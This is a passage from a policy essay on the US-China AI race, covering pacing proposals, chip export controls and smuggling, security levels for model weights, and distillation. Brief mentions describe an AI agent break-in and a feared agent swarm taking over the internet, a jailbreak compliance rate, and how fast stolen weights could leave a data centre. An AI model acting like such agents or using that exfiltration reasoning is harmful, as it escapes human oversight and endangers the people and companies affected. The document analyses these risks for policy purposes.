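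The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the race ends with the first AI. In reality, a second developer may arrive some months later with a carelessly built one, and a careful leader would still have to defend itself against it. Anthropic cites tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models.

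Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a race might also unfold over time, and later work suggests that this would help a leader with more chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that speed, a laboratory that gave up an eight-month lead to be cautious could regain it in about nine months. It could also match the Chinese laboratory's pace with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. A lead in compute would then be worth more than the lead in models that it produces. Parrack's main reservation is that none of this holds if China can steal or distil the American models.

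### Slowing down at home while slowing China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to use the lead in this way. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, which he calls pacing. One reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. Another was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believes an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

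Amodei would slow AI development rather than halt it. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits that companies in democracies agree on together, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. But he holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei therefore also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, argues that if fast AI development is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down as well.

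If the United States is 8 months ahead and China carries on at full speed, American companies can lose 8 months in total before China draws level, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. If controls cut China to three quarters of its speed for two years, China makes only 18 months' worth of progress in that time, and the American companies can lose 14 months. But once they have lost that much time, the United States has no lead left in models for its armed forces or diplomats to use.

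The rules that Amodei has proposed would cause much less delay than that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause in November and outlined a law with speed limits on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, which would add a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up. Postponing a model's first stage of training by six weeks, while other research continued, would add only two or three days.

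Those estimates weaken the complaint that pacing lets China win. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country wins either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that others build on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. Strict release rules could hurt American open-weight developers. But a two-month delay would use up only part of an eight-month lead.

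The strongest reply to Amodei comes from Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, who argues that the plan is far too small. Lifland thinks developers would have to go slowly for many years to make the risk very low, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. He thinks American companies should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing.

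Nobody knows how many years the safety work would take, so neither side can prove its case. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the present lead, so his plan needs either very effective controls or an agreement with China. If Lifland is right about how long the work would take, controls will not be enough. An immediate pause would use up some of the lead before China had agreed to anything, though Parrack's estimates suggest that the United States could recover from a short pause.

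Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, and supports the export-control bills Amodei endorses. But he objects that Anthropic, by trying to stay in front so that others will copy its safety practices, also gives them a reason to race.

### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A lead gives a country leverage only if its adversary wants something the country can grant and expects to receive it in return for cooperating.

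Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. Stan reported that the commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. The policy observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei was trying to hold China back and openly seeking a wider lead while admitting he would need its cooperation. Xiang has a point, because Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to slow down without getting chips in return, and the United States cannot use export controls as a bargaining tool if it will never lift them.

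China might still gain from a slowdown on both sides if it came to fear its own AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think that China's position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. China would then negotiate out of fear, and the American lead would have little to do with it. Leicht and Singer also point to obstacles on the American side. President Trump showed no interest in pacing, the companies had not agreed on what it would mean, and the science of verifying it was at an early stage. The United States can hardly offer China a slowdown in negotiations if the American government does not want one.

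In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so export controls evidently do not rule out all cooperation. But a hotline requires little of either government, and it is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on its most advanced models.

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, takes the opposite view of leverage. According to Rhodium Group's summary, he favours selling China enough American compute to keep it dependent, because tighter controls would only speed up its efforts to supply itself. But dependence gives leverage only over a country that cannot soon replace what it buys, and the sales strengthen the adversary in the meantime.

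Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute under each approach. If Washington let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027, then fall by 2030 to 5 if China's own chip production stayed weak, or to 3 if it grew strongly. With strict controls, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it would be 17 with weak Chinese production or 5 with strong. Strict controls would leave the United States further ahead in both cases, but they would make much less difference if Chinese production grew strongly.

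## Can advanced chips be kept from a rival state?

Rhodium Group's forecasts depend on how many AI chips China can buy, smuggle, rent and make. Governments that want to hold back a rival's AI usually start with chips, because officials can count them and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with ASML's machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

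An AI chip has two main parts. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data quickly. A manufacturer needs both, so a shortage of either one limits its output. A country's total compute, by contrast, is a sum:

compute = bought chips + smuggled chips + rented chips + home-made chips.

A government can limit a rival's own production of advanced chips by blocking just one ingredient. But limiting the rival's total supply requires blocking every route, because the rival will switch to any that stays open.

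### One gap after another

The US Commerce Department began restricting AI chips by performance in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for China that fell just under the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before Washington restricted that too in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those imports at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips.

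A ban on chips achieves little if the rival can buy the machines that make them. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that, without ASML's most advanced machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. But China can still buy ASML's next-best machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban those sales as well, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Other equipment has reached China through third countries. Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, illegally shipped $126 million worth through a Korean subsidiary, and Fortune (2026) reported that Washington fined it $252 million.

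The United States did not restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2024, by which time Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it from foreign suppliers. That same year Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of logic dies from TSMC. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Because Huawei had obtained both components abroad, the controls on chipmaking machines had done little to stop it from producing that chip.

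The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year. About a third of them will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half will use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make. Only 16% will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting advanced chips remained largely unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to China, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated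 that China was renting the equivalent of between 670,000 and 9 million H100 chips. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish the figure.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers compute for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and for companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. An operator also needs a licence if it buys chips for one purpose and later uses them to supply Chinese customers on this scale.

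"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, roughly 1% of the number required for a year-long training run at Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap.

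The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several networked sites. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. That would be enough to answer customers' questions, but hardly enough to train one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which BIS considers less of a threat. An operator must therefore know what its customers are running as well as who they are.

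Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of the final user, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. The rule also tightens a January 2025 measure that requires foreign factories to presume an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, by giving Chinese designers fewer ways to show otherwise.

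The licences for particular countries matter because it is hard to prove what a supplier knew. McGuire describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company now under investigation. In October 2023 Washington banned AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia had certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers or experience, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba as a customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which needed no licence because on paper Megaspeed was a Singapore company. Huang testified in December 2026 that he had not known at the time of any diversion to China. Under the new rule, suppliers would need a licence for such shipments whatever they knew.

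One gap remains inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. McGuire adds that American suppliers can sell AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States without a licence. One of these Chinese firms, an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur, was reportedly among Megaspeed's main suppliers.

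### How much do smugglers bring in?

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from known cases or look for discrepancies in trade records. CNAS (2025) used the first method and estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Half of these come from the case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another large share comes from 50,000 chips that Megaspeed apparently imported but that Nvidia did not find in Megaspeed's data centres.

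Some of those allegations may be false, and some smuggling never comes to light. If *A* is the alleged amount, *v* the share that really reached China and *d* the share of smuggling that anyone detects, the true total is

*A* × *v* / *d*.

Suppose that half of the 300,000 reached China. The total smuggled there would be 1.5 million if investigators detect 10% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and about 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's full model treats each case separately, but its results vary over a similar range because they also depend on the assumed detection rate.

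On the import side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between a few hundred and 12,000 chips a year. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute at the time, not counting chips rented abroad. The two methods support each other less than they seem to, because both rely heavily on the same journalists and some of the same chips.

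Trade records are a more independent way to check for chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Nanos and his co-authors, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found a far larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China reports receiving 75 times as much server value as Taiwan reports sending. They acknowledge that much of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so an ordinary server that passes through Malaysia creates the same mismatch. Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical only of AI servers. Nanos and his co-authors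 estimate that the trade visible in public statistics amounts to $11 billion or more in 2026.

They also estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions, though much of the data behind this figure is private. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 with cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, well within Epoch AI's range. Newer chips deliver more computing power per watt, so the total could be greater.

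Penalties have been small beside these sums. Fortune counted nearly $420 million in penalties in a year for smuggling chip technology to China, and 60% of that was the Applied Materials fine, which was for chipmaking machines. Selling banned chips isn't illegal inside China, so American prosecutors have to catch the suppliers elsewhere. But the new rule apparently had an effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks suspended loans for related projects.

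### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's ratio compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The transactional policy lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws its licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. These measures raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027.

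| American policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 | 5 |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 | 3 |
| Strict | Weak | 12 | 17 |
| Strict | Strong | 12 | 5 |

The worst result for the United States in 2030 under the strict policy is as good as its best result under the transactional policy. So even if strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew strongly, the United States would be no worse off in 2030, and it would have had a larger advantage until then. The comparison could change after 2030, because the United States would have little left to withhold if China made most of its own chips.

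Either policy requires Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, which would otherwise let Chinese firms get chips without any conditions. Rhodium Group considers a muddled course between the two more likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House may prevent a full commitment to either. Beijing is pursuing self-reliance whichever course Washington takes.

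### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Huang argues that every chip Nvidia cannot sell in China creates a customer for Huawei. Those customers bring in money and find faults in Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories may share more with Huawei than American ones would, since they publish much of their work anyway.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* calculates that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

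Chinese analysts make a similar case about running models, but they are more cautious about training them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the shift to Chinese chips. Xiang Ligang told Tao that the gap between the two countries' best models "could persist for quite some time", and named the most advanced chip-printing machines as a remaining bottleneck. This admission is persuasive because Xiang has no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls.

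Chinese developers also still go to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. As TechCentral noted, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions hoarding Nvidia's chips, although Huawei's founder has said there is "no need to worry" about the restrictions because clusters of weaker chips can match the best foreign systems. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), some China experts argue that nobody would smuggle chips on this scale if China had comparable ones.

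Beijing's conduct also weakens the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. *Will China win the AI race?*, from King's College London, points out that China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017, five years before the chip controls. In 2025, when Washington was again allowing sales of Nvidia's H20, Chinese regulators banned purchases of it and of another weakened Nvidia chip. The IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes that the apparent aim was to promote Chinese alternatives.

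Huawei's main problem for now is supply, so extra customers help it less than Huang's argument suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could give it in 2028, its output would be 11% of Nvidia's. A ban on finished chips therefore sends Huawei customers it cannot yet supply, while the controls on memory and machines keep it from making more chips.

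These controls work only together. If Washington banned finished chips but let China buy the chipmaking machines and memory, it would give Huawei customers and the means to serve them, which is the outcome Huang warns about. If it sold the chips but withheld the machines, it would strengthen Chinese laboratories immediately in the hope of gaining leverage later. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports a CNAS estimate that American rules would allow about 900,000 H200s into China. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those sales would supply slightly more computing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026.

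The best evidence for Huang's side is a technique that Huawei calls LogicFolding. Because SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic instead. Most of the bonding machines it needs are not covered by the controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The restrictions on printing machines have evidently pushed Huawei towards a technology that Washington does not control. But Huawei expects its first AI chip of this kind only in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips with much smaller transistors.

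### What a compute gap means for capability

Having 6 or 12 times as much compute does not make a country's models 6 or 12 times better. H100-equivalents measure only how fast chips do arithmetic, but memory often limits how fast a model can answer questions. Measured by how fast the chips can move data, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%. China is therefore at less of a disadvantage in running models than in training them, although Huawei's weaker software offsets some of the difference.

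A country with much less compute can also concentrate what it has on a single training run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. Aguirre's proposed cap corresponds to about 80,000 H100s working for a year, or 3% of that supply. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and could in theory do a run of that size alone. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that this would be much harder in practice. But present controls cannot prevent a determined China from training a very large model. They limit how many such models it can train, how many experiments it can do first, and how many people can use the results.

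A simple calculation shows how a compute gap might translate into months. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and that the follower's compute doubles each year. The largest model it can match then grows sixfold a year. If the leader has *k* times as much compute and both countries devote the same share to their best model, the follower catches up with the leader's current model after

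12 × ln *k* / ln 6

months. A ratio of 6 gives a lead of 12 months. For 2030, Rhodium's lowest ratio of 3 gives about 7 months and its highest, 17, gives about 19. Almost six times the advantage in compute produces less than three times the lead.

On these assumptions, strict controls could bring the American lead within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months. But the formula predicts a lead of about a year at Rhodium's starting ratio of 6, whereas American government testers measured about eight months in the spring of 2026. Chinese developers are evidently getting more out of their compute than the formula predicts. They may devote a larger share of it to their best models, and their designs need fewer chips. They may also be learning from American models through distillation, which needs far less compute than developing the same abilities independently.

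## Can models and know-how be kept secret?

A country that cannot buy enough chips can still steal a model's weights, train its own model on another model's answers, or learn the methods from papers and from people who know them. Customs officers cannot stop this, because nothing physical has to cross a border. The owner keeps the original and may therefore not notice the copying.

### Stealing the weights

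The American research organisation RAND (2024) produced the scale most people now use to rate protection against theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
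| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

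Model weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only enough chips to run the model. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, its highest security level for protecting weights, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some considered these limits extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

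Part of that disagreement may come from how many people use the model. If a popular service sends out a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) a second, its limit on outgoing data has to be at least 4 megabytes a second. A thief who could use that whole limit could copy a 500-gigabyte model with a trillion weights in 35 hours. A model used only by the company's own researchers might send out 10,000 tokens a second, and the same theft would take almost five months. Separate limits on each group of machines would slow a thief who controlled only one group, but more customers would still mean more traffic in which to hide a copy.

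Leading laboratories have improved their security since 2024. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level, and probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Companies do not publish their current security levels, so outsiders have to guess. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

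The companies' security promises have been modest, and a race discourages the stronger security that a lead depends on. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* noted that Anthropic says it meets its own standard, which aims to protect against most attackers. Google DeepMind recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that do AI research with almost no human help, but did not commit to them. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch argued that SL3 suited the models of the time and that real assurance would require SL5. It still advised even a safety-focused company against adopting SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful competitors would put it under pressure.

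Developers also have little official guidance. Existing data-centre standards do not define model weights as critical data, so companies have to improvise, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains. By August 2026, the American standards body, NIST, had released only a first public draft for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

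Anyone who relies on a lead should assume that a major state could steal a frontier model if it made this a top priority. One successful theft would give the thief a model as good as the leader's that day, but the thief would still need chips to run it, and the copy would gradually go out of date.

### Learning from the answers

A developer that can't steal a model can still buy its answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The student model learns little from seeing only the final number in a maths problem, but a full solution shows every step, and training on it makes the student more likely to take similar steps on new problems. American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body, distinguishes such authorised distillation from the adversarial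 kind.

On a narrow task, one AI model (the student) can learn nearly all of another model's (the teacher's) ability from a small number of its answers. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) tested this with school-level maths problems. Training the student on 2,000 worked answers recovered 96% of the teacher's mathematical capability. Training on the teacher's exact probabilities for every possible next word recovered only 57%, and training on the probabilities of just the most likely words recovered 12%. Hiding those probabilities therefore gives a company little protection, because most of what a copier needs is in the ordinary answers that customers pay for.

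Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers broad abilities less completely than narrow ones. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. R1 scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems and 72% on doctoral-level science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 94% and 62%. One with 1.5 billion scored 84% in maths but only 34% in science, where guessing would earn 25%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

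The formula for turning a compute gap into months gives a rough idea of what that is worth. If distillation cuts the follower's need for compute by a factor *d*, the lead becomes

12 × ln(*k*/*d*) / ln 6

months. With six times the compute, the leader is 12 months ahead if *d* is 1, about 7 months if *d* is 2, and under 5 months if *d* is 3. The measured lead of about 8 months corresponds to a *d* of 1.8. That figure covers everything Chinese developers do to save compute, not only distillation, and everything that holds them back, such as Huawei's weaker software. Distillation could therefore be worth more than 1.8, but if it saved compute several-fold across the board, the lead should be smaller than it is.

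*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post from Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, describes distilled answers as mostly a starting point. The largest gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from its own successes. A company can't buy that experience from a competitor, and producing it takes a lot of compute. The post also suggests that Chinese companies could hire human experts to write the starting data, and that they distil because it is much cheaper. If so, cutting off their access to distillation would raise their costs more than it would limit how capable their models could become.

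Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that distillation helps most with skills that the student model's developer has no system for training. Kimi K3 may be an example. It was excellent at building web pages but far behind in the cyberattack tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain the difference. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed more generally that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

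### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) is the US government's fullest accusation. The National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published this joint advisory on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed as Z.AI). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that the companies hid behind intermediaries and broke the American companies' terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

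The agencies list the models that each company allegedly copied and the skills it wanted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, and they cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to support this. That is weak evidence, because a company can copy a great deal and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

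At least one entry in the list also cannot be correct as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek may have used those models for later versions.

Most of the public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives Anthropic's count as at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts, and that the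 narrowing gap between American and Chinese models is not proof that distillation is the cause. DeepSeek's low figure fits poorly with the idea that copying is central to its work, although it may have used other companies' models more than Claude.

Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes published Chinese papers on distilling the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models, many by researchers with military ties. These papers make it hard to dismiss the whole accusation as an invention, but they do not show how much any commercial model gained from distillation.

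China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. They also report that the ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

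The technique is normal, as the ministry says and the agencies had already conceded. As Chen and Li report it, the ministry's reply does not address the fake accounts. American companies can also legally download Chinese open-weight models, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes a position between those of the two governments. He would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, which no law could effectively ban because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own changes to reinforcement learning. He expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, which is the most reasonable estimate given the available measurements.

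### Selling answers without teaching competitors

A model earns money and does good only if many people can use it, and every answer they receive could also train a competing model. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe this conflict mathematically. For a given question, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and let *v*(*y*) be how much a student would learn from it. The company may change its answers to teach less, but only within a limit, because customers want answers close to the original. Its best defence is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

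*p*(*y*) × e^(−λ*v*(*y*)),

where λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a full explanation, with a *v* of 1, or a bare one, with a *v* of 0. At a λ of 1, the chance of the full explanation falls from 50% to 27%, and at a λ of 3 it falls to 5%. An honest customer who wanted the explanation loses it too.

Allouah and colleagues also found that such defences are weaker than earlier tests implied, because those tests assumed a student that learns equally from everything it receives. The best existing defences still let students that made better use of the same answers raise their accuracy by roughly half. The defences also require more computing. On school-level maths, the strongest had a computing overhead of about 2.9 times, compared with 1.6 times for a less demanding one the researchers designed.

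A company can instead try to identify the distillers. The three American agencies recommend that companies subtly worsen their answers to suspects. Distillers are presumably rare among customers, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. Those honest customers would also get worse answers, and a business that relies on them for its code may never find out why the code got worse.

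Blocking most distillation may not be enough either. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of that, MiniMax would still have had 10 billion. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but companies can also buy conversations from third parties.

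Anthropic introduced new defences in October (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026), and they may be having some effect. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the new rule on rented chips, were delaying models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Because the two measures came within weeks of each other, it is not yet clear how much of the delay each has caused. The clearest figure concerns access to chips and comes from Moonshot, which expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

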